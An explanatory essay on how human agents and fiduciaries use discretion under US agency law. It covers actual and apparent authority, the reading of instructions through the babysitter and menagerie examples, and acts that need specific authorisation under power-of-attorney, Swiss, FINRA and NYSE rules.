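# How human assistants and fiduciaries handle discretion on a principal's behalf

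## Principals, agents and fiduciaries

People often hand part of their affairs to someone else. An executive assistant runs a manager's diary and correspondence, and a trustee looks after money for children too young to manage it. Anyone who takes on such work soon faces a decision that nobody has told them how to make, and has to work out whether it is theirs to make. In the United States, agency and fiduciary law mainly govern the legal side of this problem, and offices settle most of the rest by habit.

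Suppose a self-employed consultant's assistant is going through his inbox one evening and finds a message from a hotel. The hotel is offering its conference room and twenty bedrooms for his October workshop, at last year's price, if someone confirms by midnight. He is on a flight that lands at six the next morning. She can confirm the booking. She can try to ask him first, over the airline's wifi or through a colleague travelling with him. She can draft an acceptance for him to send, which will probably go out too late unless he checks his phone. She can confirm and write to him immediately, so that he can cancel on landing if the hotel allows it. Or she can let the offer lapse.

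None of these options is clearly right on the facts so far. The choice depends partly on whether she booked the same hotel last year, what cancelling would cost, and whether he has said anything about moving the workshop elsewhere. Leaving the message alone is not necessarily safe either, since he pays if the price doubles on Friday.

### The basic terms

A *principal* is a person for whom someone else acts, in this case the consultant. An *agent* is a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control, as the assistant did when she took the job. An *instruction* is anything the principal tells the agent to do or not to do, such as "never commit me to more than $5,000 without asking". *Discretion* is the choice that the instructions leave to the agent. If the consultant says only "find us somewhere for October", the assistant can choose the hotel.

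A principal cannot get rid of discretion by writing longer instructions. Sitkoff (2013) argues that nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet, and that giving an instruction for each foreseeable one is hardly ever practical. The consultant could forbid his assistant to accept anything in his absence, but he would then lose the hotel and much of the reason for having an assistant. If he leaves her room to choose, he can't see everything she does with it and she may use it for her own ends, which is why every agent owes a duty of loyalty.

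American lawyers turn to a Restatement for the legal definitions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, writes Restatements to set out the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The Institute explains that it addresses them mainly to courts and words them as a judge would announce a rule, rather than as statutory commands (American Law Institute, 2025). Restatements are not binding, but they carry a good deal of weight. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, reports that law students learn to regard them as "highly persuasive" and that courts in every American jurisdiction cite them.

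The current Restatement of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), which replaced a 1958 version. The institute's *The ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no successor among the projects open to members. Deborah DeMott of Duke University was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting it, and has also written much of the commentary on it, so she is a good guide to its meaning though hardly a detached critic. Her *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* finds only muted differences between states' rules. Seven states have put much of their agency law into statutes, and their courts often reach the same results as courts applying the common law.

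The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in section 1.01 as a fiduciary relationship. The principal must show assent to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent must agree to do so. The parties rarely need a document, and they don't need a contract or a fee. In *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, Kleinberger (2011) gives the example of a law student who asks a friend to make sure the caterer adds some dishes to a graduation buffet. The friend becomes her agent by saying yes. The dry cleaner who presses the student's suit is not her agent, because neither of them has agreed that he acts on her behalf and under her control. Kleinberger adds that an agent may be a human being or an organisation, but not a machine or a computer program.

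Control is the element of agency that people most often overlook. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal after the state's own officials had declined to. They said they were agents of the state. Although a majority had voted for the measure, the Supreme Court disagreed, because nobody could tell the sponsors which arguments to make and they owed the people of California no fiduciary duty.

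### Two kinds of authority

Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wishes her to do it, based on what he has said or done towards her. If the consultant said on Monday "take the hotel if they match last year", his assistant has actual authority to confirm on Thursday. The belief must be both reasonable and actually held. Kleinberger repeats an illustration from the Restatement in which a photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. Under terms printed on the back of one cheque, endorsing it gives up all claims against the publisher. The manager believes that his job is only to bank the money, so he has no actual authority to give up the claims, even if a more confident manager could reasonably have thought otherwise.

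*Apparent authority* (section 2.03) exists when someone dealing with the agent reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that she has authority. If the consultant told the hotel in the spring that his assistant handles all his bookings, the hotel can hold him to her confirmation, even if he has since told her privately to stop.

An agent can have the power to commit her principal without having the right to. In Kleinberger's example, Rachael, who owns a service station, promotes Sam to general manager but tells him to leave ordering batteries and tires to her. Sam orders batteries anyway. Rachael has to honour the order, because service station managers ordinarily place such orders and the supplier had no way of knowing about her restriction. Sam is liable to Rachael for disobeying her. An agent can also keep this power after she is dismissed. Her actual authority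 ends as soon as she has notice of the dismissal, but her apparent authority lasts for as long as outsiders can still reasonably believe that she has the job.

The hotel may well be able to rely on a confirmation from the assistant. Whether she should send it is between her and her employer, and depends on her actual authority.

### Extending a principal and replacing one

A *fiduciary* is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it loyally for that person, like a guardian who manages a child's inheritance. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, Miller counts among fiduciary relationships those of trustee and beneficiary, director and corporation, agent and principal, lawyer and client, and guardian and ward. He also includes doctors and parents, though courts agree less about them. All agents are fiduciaries, but so are many people who are not agents.

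DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, and contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes for the person they serve. The difference is whether anyone can give them orders. An agent's principal can change his mind and send new instructions halfway through the job, and what the agent does within her authority directly changes his legal position. She must carry out his instructions as she reasonably understands he would want when she acts, which may not be what he wanted when he gave them. An agency therefore needs a living principal, and his death ends her actual authority once she has notice of it.

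A principal cannot easily give up this control. Even if the consultant had promised his assistant in writing that she alone would choose venues, he could still order her not to book this one. She might have a claim against him for breaking the promise, but she would not have authority to book the venue.

A trustee, by contrast, holds property that someone else (the settlor) has handed over for the benefit of others, and decides what to do with it under the settlor's terms. The beneficiaries may ask for money, and may go to court if the trustee breaks those terms, but they cannot give the trustee orders. If a nineteen-year-old beneficiary wants money for a motorcycle, the trustee has to judge whether the terms allow the payment and whether it is a sensible use of the money.

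An assistant who is unsure what her employer wants can, at least in principle, ask, and the employer's answer settles the question. A trustee can consult the beneficiaries, and would often be wise to, but still has to make the decision. The consultant's assistant does not become his substitute just because he is out of reach for some hours on his overnight flight.

Rank has little to do with whether someone is an agent. The chief executive of a large company has far more discretion than most trustees, but she is still an agent because the board of directors can give her instructions. DeMott notes that in a 2016 case about Yahoo, a Delaware court held that the chief executive may have breached her duty by not following the board's directions on hiring her second-in-command.

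Some roles cross the line. A trustee who must take orders from the settlor or the beneficiaries is also an agent, and the Restatement calls such a trustee an "agent-trustee". A power of attorney, the document by which one person authorises another to act for them, can cross it over time. Ordinarily the agent's authority ends when she learns that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to make the decisions in question, or that a court has found so. Section 3.08, however, allows a written document to make the authority continue after that point or begin only then. The holder of such a "durable" power may spend years as an ordinary agent, taking instructions from an ageing parent, until the parent can no longer give any. She is still legally an agent, but in practice she has become much more like a substitute for the parent.

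| Role | Who can instruct them | Can the principal still supervise? | What happens if they overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive assistant | The employer, at any time | Yes, often daily | Usually a reprimand or dismissal; in law she also owes the employer any loss |
| Holder of a power of attorney | The person who granted it, while that person has capacity | Yes at first; under a durable power, perhaps not later | Owes the principal the loss, though a principal without capacity needs someone else to pursue it |
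| Broker | The client, order by order, or in general terms if the broker manages the account | Yes, though in a managed account mostly after the trades | Owes the client the loss; regulators may also impose penalties |
| Lawyer | The client, within the law | Yes, though many clients cannot judge the work | A malpractice claim, and possibly professional discipline |
| Trustee | Ordinarily nobody; the terms of the trust bind the trustee | No; beneficiaries can object and sue | A court can order the trustee to restore the loss, and can remove the trustee |

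According to DeMott, the loss an agent has to cover is often the cost of a deal the agent had only apparent authority to make. It can also be the principal's legal bill for successfully defending against an outsider's claim.

How long a broker's fiduciary duties last depends on who chooses the trades. If the client does, the duties begin when the client places an order and end when the broker carries it out, perhaps a few seconds later. If the broker manages the account at his own discretion, the duties continue between trades. Agents also do some things for clients in a different capacity. A broker who has lent a client money to buy shares is also a creditor, and if the account falls below the agreed level, the loan agreement permits him to sell the shares over the client's protests. Auction houses have similar rights in their contracts with sellers. They can bring in outside experts on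 a painting even when its owner, their principal, has told them not to.

### The employed assistant

Most executive assistants are employees, and the Restatement treats all employees as agents. Cooney (2009), in *Employee Fiduciary Duties*, quotes its official comment that this includes employees who never deal with anyone outside the organisation. But Cooney also cites a 1954 Iowa decision that an employee is not always an agent, and argues that holding a stock clerk to the same duty of loyalty as an executive gives employers an unearned advantage. The American Law Institute, which produced that Restatement, takes a narrower position in its Restatement of Employment Law. DeMott (2015), in *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace*, explains that the latter puts fiduciary duties only on employees in a position of trust and confidence, a group that DeMott reads as extending beyond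 senior management. An assistant who opens her employer's mail and answers some of it in his name would very likely belong to this group, so the dispute changes little for her.

The law has little direct bearing on most of an assistant's daily work. Moving a meeting or deciding which of sixty messages her employer needs to see before lunch doesn't commit him to anything that anyone could sue over. An American employer can also usually deal with an assistant who goes too far without a lawsuit. According to *Agency and Employment Law*, employment under a contract is rare in the United States today, and protection against dismissal without just cause belongs mainly to groups such as tenured professors and some union members. What an assistant may do without asking depends largely on what she and her employer have become used to.

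However, habits of that sort can become legal authority. In another of Kleinberger's examples, the mechanics at Rachael's service station have for years given regular customers ten percent off major jobs. Rachael never approved the discount, but she knew about it and did not object, which is enough to give the mechanics actual authority to keep offering it. Likewise, if the assistant confirmed the October hotel booking herself in each of the past three years, and the consultant saw the confirmations and did not object, she probably has actual authority to confirm again tonight, provided that the terms are much the same and nothing since then suggests that he has changed his mind.

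## How an agent should read an instruction

The consultant's assistant can point to three years of October bookings that the consultant saw and never questioned. Most instructions come with less history, and the agent has to work out from a few words what she may do. Under Section 2.02 of the Restatement, as given in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent has actual authority for any act that the principal's words or conduct towards her designate or imply, and for "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how she reasonably understands his words and aims when she decides what to do.

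Much of this is common sense. An auctioneer hired to sell a man's furniture may accept bids even if the man never mentioned them, because that is how auctioneers sell. A driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the sender's behalf, but not something unrelated to the trip, such as a games console. One of the Restatement's illustrations is less clear-cut. The adult members of a family, who each own a share of some land, authorise the head of the family to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber there under a lease. Giving him the land might well end the lawsuit, but permission to settle gives the head of the family little reason to believe that the relatives are willing to give up their shares.

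Whether a reading is reasonable depends first on what the agent knows. If she knows what the principal means by an expression, she must use that meaning, however eccentric. If an assistant knows that her boss, a consultant, uses "downtown" for the few streets around his office, she can't book him a hotel in the city centre because a map calls that area downtown. If the agent knows of no special meaning, she must read the words as a reasonable person in her position would in context. The context includes the facts she has notice of and her fiduciary duty to the principal, so she may not pick whichever reading suits her. If the consultant's email is ambiguous, his assistant must look for what he most likely meant, whereas a hotel can, without disloyalty, argue for the reading that earns it the most money.

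### Why the moment of acting matters

A court interpreting a contract generally looks for what the parties meant when they made it. An agent goes by what her principal wants when she acts, since his circumstances keep changing. Suppose a consultant tells his assistant on Monday to book a hotel for a workshop if its offer matches last year's. On Wednesday, the client paying for the workshop writes to cancel, and the assistant reads the message. On Thursday, the hotel makes an offer that meets the consultant's condition. The assistant can hardly believe that he still wants twenty bedrooms, so she no longer has actual authority to book them, even if he has never withdrawn the instruction.

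If he decides halfway across the Atlantic to hold the workshop in his own office and tells nobody, her confirmation that evening is still within her authority. Anyone who judges her afterwards has to go by what she had reason to believe on Thursday night, without counting what everybody learned on Friday.

### What goes without saying

Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist, explained in the 1830s why no instruction is complete. In a passage reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counts eight things she has left out. The servant should go straight away, or once he has finished his other work, or the next day if she asks in the evening. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, choose the best he can get at a fair price, and go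 to the family's butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change and do nothing nasty to the meat, which is for the family and not for himself.

Lieber thought that listing all eight would not have helped the housekeeper much, because each would need explaining in turn, for example how far away a convenient stall could be. He also thought that past a certain point extra detail did harm, because it gave a reader in bad faith more to exploit.

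The eight also differ in who could be expected to know them. Any honest stranger would know to return the change, but only someone who has worked in the house knows which cut goes into the soup. A servant on his first day has to ask or guess, and he may well guess wrong. In the terms of section 2.02, he has notice of fewer circumstances than a servant who has been there for years, so he can infer less from the same three words.

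In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the Secretary of Education's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a statute that let him "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and wrote separately to defend the "major questions doctrine", under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants to give officials a power of vast economic or political significance. She argued that people understand everyday delegation in much the same way, and gave the example of a babysitter, who has far more opportunity than Lieber's servant to do something dramatic. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Agency 3d* notes that she also quoted section 2.02.

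In one of her examples, which the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported, a grocer who usually stocks 200 apples sends a clerk to the orchard to buy more. The clerk has no authority to buy 1,000. In the other, a parent going away for the weekend hands a babysitter a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel.

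Barrett accepted that the trip might fit the literal words of the instruction, but thought it "highly doubtful" that it fitted a reasonable understanding of them. A parent who says this normally means an ice cream parlour or a cinema. The answer could change, she said, if the parent had left park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were or mentioned a budget of $2,000. It could also change if the babysitter was the children's grandparent or had taken them on such trips before. These clues all come from outside the instruction, and the parent need not have communicated all of them.

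### What people think the babysitter may do

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested Barrett's intuition on ordinary Americans. They recruited 500 people online and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed their checks. Participants read that a parent had hired a babysitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night and had said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five versions of what the babysitter did, judged whether it followed or violated the instruction, and rated it from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). A second survey, with 445 usable sets of answers, repeated these questions and also asked participants whether they had children.

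| What the babysitter did | "Violated", first survey | "Violated", second survey | "Violated", parents in second survey | Average rating, first survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games with them and did not use the credit card | 49% | 30% | 26% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4.68 |
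| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 18% | 3.12 |
| Used the card only to rent a film that the babysitter watched alone | 89% | 81% | 79% | 3.32 |

Hardly anyone thought that the amusement park broke the instruction, and most people thought that even the alligator didn't. They judged the babysitter who spent the money on himself much more harshly. Nearly half of the first group who read about the card games also called those a violation, although people rated the games more reasonable than the park. Apparently an agent can fall short by using a permission too little as well as too much.

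Participants' judgments about violation correlated more strongly with what they took to be the literal meaning of the instruction (0.67) than with what they took to be its purpose (0.49). Their ratings of reasonableness correlated with purpose (0.63). So a person can think that the babysitter kept to the instruction and still think that the trip was a rather poor way of carrying it out. Under section 2.02, an agent's authority depends on her reasonable understanding of the principal's aims, so literal compliance doesn't settle whether she acted with authority.

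Ilan Wurman, a law professor who defends the major questions doctrine on different grounds from Barrett's, objected that asking survey respondents whether the trip violated the instruction practically forces a literal answer. Tobia and colleagues therefore added two questions to the second survey. 85 percent agreed that the instruction authorised the trip, but only 57 percent agreed that an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. The second of these questions comes closest to section 2.02. If the five stories went to groups of equal size, only about 90 people answered it about the park, so 57 percent is hard to tell from an even split. Every story also ended with the children having fun, which the babysitter could not have known on Saturday morning.

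Josh Blackman, another law professor, asked in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* whether readers would let a babysitter take their children on such a trip without express authorisation. He suggested looking at parents' opinions in particular. The parents in the second survey answered much like everyone else. But they made up 38 percent of the sample, so perhaps only 34 of them judged the amusement park trip, and 7 percent of 34 is two or three people.

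Ilya Somin had shared Barrett's intuition, but conceded in *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the results surprised him and counted against his view. But he pointed out that someone who looks after children alone for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority over them. The parents are probably also paying her $20 to $25 an hour or more, so another $200 or $300 for tickets and a hotel may not add much to the bill. If he is right, participants saw the trip as a modest extension of the trust the babysitter already had. They might then be stricter with a teenager who comes for three hours on a Friday, though neither survey tested that.

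Tobia and colleagues tested whether people find a statement less clear when more depends on it. In their story, Bob has a cheque to deposit and is thinking of coming back to the bank on Saturday. In one version the delay matters little, and in the other a large debit will hit his account on Sunday, with only the cheque to cover it. Participants also read one of four statements of the bank's opening hours. Raising the stakes made no difference to whether they found the statement clear, but the share who agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open fell from 95 to 86 percent. The effect is small, though it seems sensible for an agent to respond the same way. "Find us somewhere for October" means the same whether the hotel costs $5,000 or $50,000, but the larger bill is a good reason to want better evidence of what the principal had in mind.

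In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about the president's power to impose tariffs, Justice Gorsuch (2026) explained the babysitter example differently from Barrett. Children do have fun on rollercoasters, so in his view the words alone cannot rule out the trip. He reasoned that the babysitter is the parents' agent, and an agent needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. He observed that the same trip might well be fine if one parent had left the children with the other.

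He supported this with old agency cases. In 1870 a Missouri court held that the power to sell casks of whiskey did not include the unusual power to guarantee the buyer against their later seizure. In 1841 an English court decided that the manager of a mine could not borrow money for it on the owner's credit, even in a sudden emergency. Barrett, replying to Gorsuch in the tariff case, thought they might disagree only about how clear the permission has to be. She would accept less obvious clues than he would.

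The surveys support Gorsuch's view that the parent's words cover the trip, since most people read them that way. But he also believes that the norm about babysitters is deeply rooted in American society, and the 85 percent who considered the trip authorised did not apply it. An agent can leave some of this dispute to judges. Section 2.02 already makes her fiduciary duty part of the context, so she has to consider what this particular parent would want. A babysitter who has never taken the children further than the local swimming pool has little reason to think the parent would want her to take them to a hotel. For some acts, the law goes further and requires permission that specifically names the act.

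### The menagerie

The babysitter has little to help her interpret vague words, but the agent in DeMott's examples knows rather more about what her principal wants. The principal owns a menagerie and tells her, "Buy no more horses." Then one of the horses dies. Whether she may replace it depends on why he gave the order. If the stables were full, a replacement would fill the empty stall and put him back where he wanted to be. If he was worried about the price of hay, the death has cut his costs and a new horse would raise them again. An agent who doesn't know the reason should follow the instruction literally until she can find out.

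Suppose instead that no horse dies, but somebody offers the agent a good one very cheaply. Nothing the owner was relying on when he forbade purchases has changed, though she may feel sure he would be pleased with the horse. An owner who forbids purchases presumably knows that bargains turn up from time to time, and a ban is most needed when they do. But if she knew that he had stopped buying only because horses had become too expensive, the low price would remove the reason for the ban, much as the empty stall did.

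The owner next gives her $100,000 to spend "as you see fit". She would like to buy cobras, but she knows that he refuses to have them. The phrase does not cover the cobras, even though a stranger would see no objection to snakes in wording this broad. Her knowledge of what he means takes priority over a stranger's reading of his words. If he had never shown any dislike of snakes, and she had no other reason to suspect one, she could reasonably believe that she was free to buy cobras. Broad wording lets an agent choose only among the things that, as far as she knows, the principal might want.

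The case is harder when the owner only slightly prefers one buyer to another. The agent knows this but sells to the other buyer for a charitable reason, perhaps because he runs a struggling children's zoo. She gains nothing herself and the owner loses very little, but DeMott still counts this as a failure to represent the owner.

An agent can also fail the owner by following his instructions literally. Suppose he has promised twelve horses to a country fair, and has exactly twelve when he tells the agent to buy no more. Then one dies, and the agent can see that he has forgotten the fair. If she does nothing, she will have done exactly as he told her, but he will break his promise. She has to read his words in light of her duty to him, so she can't justify doing nothing by a reading that she knows will hurt him. She has to remind him about the fair, though this doesn't necessarily mean that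 she may buy a horse.

An agent should still be careful about trusting her own sense of what the principal wants. In another of DeMott's examples, a patrol ordered only to look around and report comes across an enemy general with no guard. Capturing him seems so obviously worthwhile that the patrol's leader may conclude that the commander would want it and failed to foresee the chance. But the commander knows something the patrol does not, perhaps that the general is secretly negotiating a surrender or is unknowingly passing false information to his own side.

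The patrol can see the opportunity but knows little of the plan. The agent with the cheap horse could be in the same position, since the owner may be about to sell the whole menagerie without having told anyone. She has more reason to trust her own judgment when she has information the principal lacks, as with the dead horse or the client's message that the consultant has not yet read. Even then, she can know about one change and be unaware of another, so knowing more about one point does not make her the better judge of the whole.

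### Kindness at the principal's expense

Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher who taught at Columbia, disagreed with DeMott's strict view on known preferences and would allow an agent some well-meant departures from them. The sale to the children's zoo is a good test because it involves no greed or carelessness.

The argument for DeMott's position starts from the fact that an agent's authorised acts count as her principal's, so the owner is the one who sells the animal. The agent knows who he would prefer to have it, and even a slight preference is still his. If she goes against it for her own reasons, the sale carries out her wishes in his name, and he bears the consequences. A generous motive may make her a nicer person than an agent who takes a bribe, but the wishes are still hers, so she has failed to represent him even if the sale does some good.

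On Greenawalt's view, loyalty to a principal leaves room for a few departures from instructions. People seldom intend every preference they mention to be binding, and an owner who only slightly prefers one buyer would probably give way for a fairly modest reason. The agent also had moral obligations to other people before she took the job, and she still has them. When a departure would barely hurt the owner and would greatly help someone else, strict obedience would require her to do something she could not easily justify if she were acting for herself.

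Greenawalt is right about how people speak, but that doesn't fully support his conclusion. If the owner would gladly make an exception for the zoo, and the agent has good reason to think so, then selling to the zoo is what he wants and DeMott has no reason to object. The two positions differ only when the owner, as far as the agent can tell, would say no. In that case, the argument for departing from the instruction has to rest on the agent's own obligations. Those might justify her in refusing to make the sale, resigning, or giving the zoo some of her own money, but it is much harder to see how they entitle her to be charitable with his property.

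She also has to be right that the preference is slight. She may have only a remark that he would "rather it went to" the first buyer, and people do not always explain such remarks. The first buyer may once have done him a favour, or may be about to lend him money. Like the patrol, she would be weighing his reasons without knowing what they are.

Greenawalt's position is more persuasive as a view about blame. An owner who learned that his agent had passed over his favoured buyer to help a children's zoo might well forgive her, and probably should not dismiss her. A family would have less reason to forgive the babysitter who used its credit card to rent himself a film. But the owner can forgive the agent and still say that the sale was not hers to make. In most real sales, she could tell him about the zoo first and let him decide whether to be generous.

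## Decisions that general permission does not cover

Under comment h to section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent needs specific authorisation to give away her principal's property, and a broadly worded instruction does not supply it. The agent who sold an animal to the wrong buyer at least brought the owner some money. She would be in a much weaker position if she had given it to the children's zoo, even if the owner had told her to run the menagerie as she saw fit.

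A principal can hand over much of his business in a few general words, but certain acts require a *specific grant*, meaning permission that names the kind of act. Most professions that act for others have a version of this rule, though legislators, stock exchanges and bar associations have drawn up quite different lists of the acts it covers.

### Powers of attorney

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft such laws. Most American states have since adopted some version of it. If a widow signs a power of attorney that lets her daughter do "all acts that a principal could do", section 201(c) lets the daughter sell or mortgage her mother's house, trade her shares, borrow in her name and settle her lawsuits, but the daughter can't use her mother's money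 to send a grandson $50 for his birthday.

Gifts are among the acts for which section 201(a) requires an express grant. Without one, an agent may not:

- create, change or end a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, under which one co-owner takes the whole when the other dies
- create or change a beneficiary designation, for instance on a life insurance policy
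- pass the authority on to someone else
- waive the principal's right to a survivor's pension or annuity
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for another person and is free to delegate
- refuse property, such as an inheritance, on the principal's behalf (an optional item for states)

NCCUSL chose these acts because of the risk they pose to the principal's property and to her estate plan, which sets out who inherits it. Some of them cost her nothing in her lifetime. If the daughter replaces her brother as the beneficiary of their mother's life insurance, the mother's bank balance stays the same, and she may well die before anyone discovers the change.

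Fewer decisions used to require express authority. Under NCCUSL's 1988 model form, an agent with general authority over insurance could name beneficiaries, and one with general authority over retirement plans could waive survivor benefits. Before the 2006 Act, an editorial board surveyed lawyers in the field and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than seventy percent agreed that an agent should need express authority to make gifts. The survey is good evidence of professional opinion, but lawyers who deal with the problems caused by bad powers of attorney may expect more trouble than the people who sign them.

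The list also compensates for a check that the Act removes elsewhere. Banks and others had often refused to honour powers of attorney. The Act requires them, with some exceptions, to accept one that the principal has acknowledged before a notary, and it does not require them to investigate the agent. The principal therefore has to consider the dangerous acts when she signs. The Act's optional form prints a warning above those acts and asks her to initial each one she wants to allow. For ordinary subjects such as taxes and real property, she can initial a single line marked "All Preceding Subjects", but the form has no such line for the reserved acts.

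Even if the principal initials the line for gifts, section 217 limits gifts to each recipient to the annual federal gift tax exclusion, unless the document provides otherwise. The exclusion is $19,000 in 2026, and the limit doubles if the principal's spouse agrees to split the gift for tax purposes. There is no limit on the total, so the daughter could in theory give $19,000 a year to each of six relatives, $114,000 in all, as long as the gifts fitted her mother's objectives or, if she did not know them, her mother's interests.

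Under section 201(b), an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant also needs express permission to benefit herself or anyone she has a legal duty to support. Without it, a paid carer with authority to make gifts can send money to the widow's grandchildren but not to the carer's own small son. If the widow's daughter is the agent, she can use the same authority to make gifts to herself. NCCUSL intended the exemption for cases such as a wife continuing the family's annual gifts, but it can equally help a greedy son enrich himself, and the principal's protection then depends mostly on the son's general duties as a fiduciary.

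Swiss law excludes a different set of acts from general permission. Article 396 of the Code of Obligations covers the mandate, a contract in which one person agrees to carry out business for another. If the parties have not fixed the mandate's scope, the nature of the business determines it. The mandate includes the legal acts involved in carrying out that business, much as section 2.02 covers incidental acts. In the German text of droit-bilingue.ch's *Code of Obligations*, the article's third paragraph requires special authority for settlements, arbitration, bills of exchange (tradable written orders or promises to pay), sales and mortgages of land, and gifts.

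| Act | General power under the Uniform Act | Swiss mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a gift | Needs a specific grant | Needs special authority |
| Sell or mortgage land | Covered | Needs special authority |
| Settle a lawsuit | Covered | Needs special authority |
| Agree to arbitration | Covered | Needs special authority |
| Sign a bill of exchange | Covered | Needs special authority |
| Change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy | Needs a specific grant | Not on the list |
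| Pass the authority to someone else | Needs a specific grant | Not on the list, though article 398 normally requires personal performance |

Only gifts appear on both lists. The most likely explanation is that the two laws are meant for different kinds of principals. Someone who gives a Swiss lawyer or property manager a mandate can usually still answer questions, so a requirement to ask before selling his land causes him little trouble. An American power of attorney often has to work after the principal has lost the capacity to answer. If the daughter needed specific permission to sell the house, and her mother had developed dementia without giving it, the family would have to go to court before selling it to pay for a nursing home. NCCUSL assumes that most people sign these documents partly to avoid a court-appointed guardian.

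### Brokers

A client can let a stockbroker choose her investments, but only if she authorises it in writing. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms, requires her to name the individual or individuals who may use discretion in her account. If her broker leaves, the permission does not pass to the colleague who replaces him. The firm must then accept the account in writing. After that, a designated person at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review the account to catch excessive trading, which is disloyal when its purpose is to earn commissions.

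FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015), which sought comment on a rewritten rule, explained that supervisors could approve trades after the event and in batches, provided they did so promptly. Approval after the event can't stop a bad trade, but it may well prevent another. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-63* (2009) proposed stating explicitly that the approver must be someone other than the broker who holds the discretion. The present rule still doesn't state this, although approval would serve little purpose if brokers could approve their own orders.

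If the client tells her broker, "Buy 100 shares of X when the price looks right," he can go ahead without written authority, because the rule exempts discretion over time and price when the client has ordered a definite amount of a specified security. If she says, "Invest $10,000 in something suitable," he needs written authority and the firm's acceptance, because he would be choosing what she owns.

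The amount of money doesn't explain the difference. At $300 a share, the order for X comes to $30,000, three times the amount in the other instruction. But the broker has little freedom in buying X, and the worst he can do within a day is pay that day's highest price. If he is told to buy "something suitable," he could choose a bond fund or a small mining company.

The exemption normally lapses at the end of the business day on which the client gives the instruction, unless she signs and dates a specific written extension. Some orders from institutions have a separate exception. In every case the broker must note on the order ticket that he used his discretion. The time limit matters because a broker who could wait until spring for the right price would in effect be deciding whether his client should own X at all.

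Rule 3260 also allows a firm to treat silence as permission in one narrow case. The firm may move many clients at once from one money market fund to another, for example when the funds merge, if it has written to them at least 30 days earlier and they have not objected. The letter must compare the two funds' fees and objectives and include the new fund's prospectus. Money market funds are designed to hold a steady value and the exchange is made at net asset value, so a client who never opens the letter is unlikely to lose much.

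FINRA last amended the rule in May 2019 and never adopted the 2009 and 2015 rewrites. The titles of FINRA's *Notices* from spring to 30 November 2026 list no amendments to it. A notice from early 2026 covers negative consent, the industry's term for permission by silence, but it concerns transferring whole accounts between firms.

### Shareholders who do not reply

Brokers also act for clients who have given no instructions. Most investors hold their shares through a broker or bank, which is listed in the company's records in their place. The SEC (2009), the federal securities regulator, cited an estimate that about 85 percent of exchange-traded shares were held this way. Before a shareholders' meeting, the broker forwards the voting papers and asks each client how to vote, but many never answer.

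Under New York Stock Exchange Rule 452 and a companion rule, a broker may vote a client's shares at his own discretion on routine matters, such as approving the company's choice of auditor, if he sent the client the papers at least fifteen days before the meeting and has heard nothing by the tenth day before it. In 2009 the rule listed eighteen matters on which he generally could not do so, including mergers, new preferred stock, share-based pay plans and the purchase or sale of assets worth roughly a fifth of the company.

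Until 2010, uncontested elections of directors counted as routine. With one candidate for each seat, the vote seemed a formality. Then investors began running "just vote no" campaigns, urging other shareholders to withhold their votes from directors they blamed for poor performance. The exchange did not consider these elections contested, so brokers kept voting in them, and some commenters told the SEC that brokers tended to side with management. Critics feared that brokers' votes had kept unpopular directors in their seats in some campaigns.

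The SEC approved the exchange's proposal to end the practice for meetings from January 2010 onwards, with an exception for investment companies such as mutual funds. Of the 137 people and organisations that commented, 28 explicitly supported the change, 12 explicitly opposed it and 95 others expressed concerns. Many of those 95 worried about the quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part for a meeting to be valid. One commenter calculated that without brokers' votes, 23 percent of companies on the exchange would have missed their quorum in 2004. The SEC answered that brokers could still vote on auditors, which would help companies reach a quorum.

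A client who owns 100 shares in a large company loses almost nothing if her broker votes for a director she would have opposed. But when brokers cast thousands of these votes, they harm mainly the shareholders who did reply. The ban on these votes in director elections therefore protects the election at least as much as the client, unlike the rules on the widow's property.

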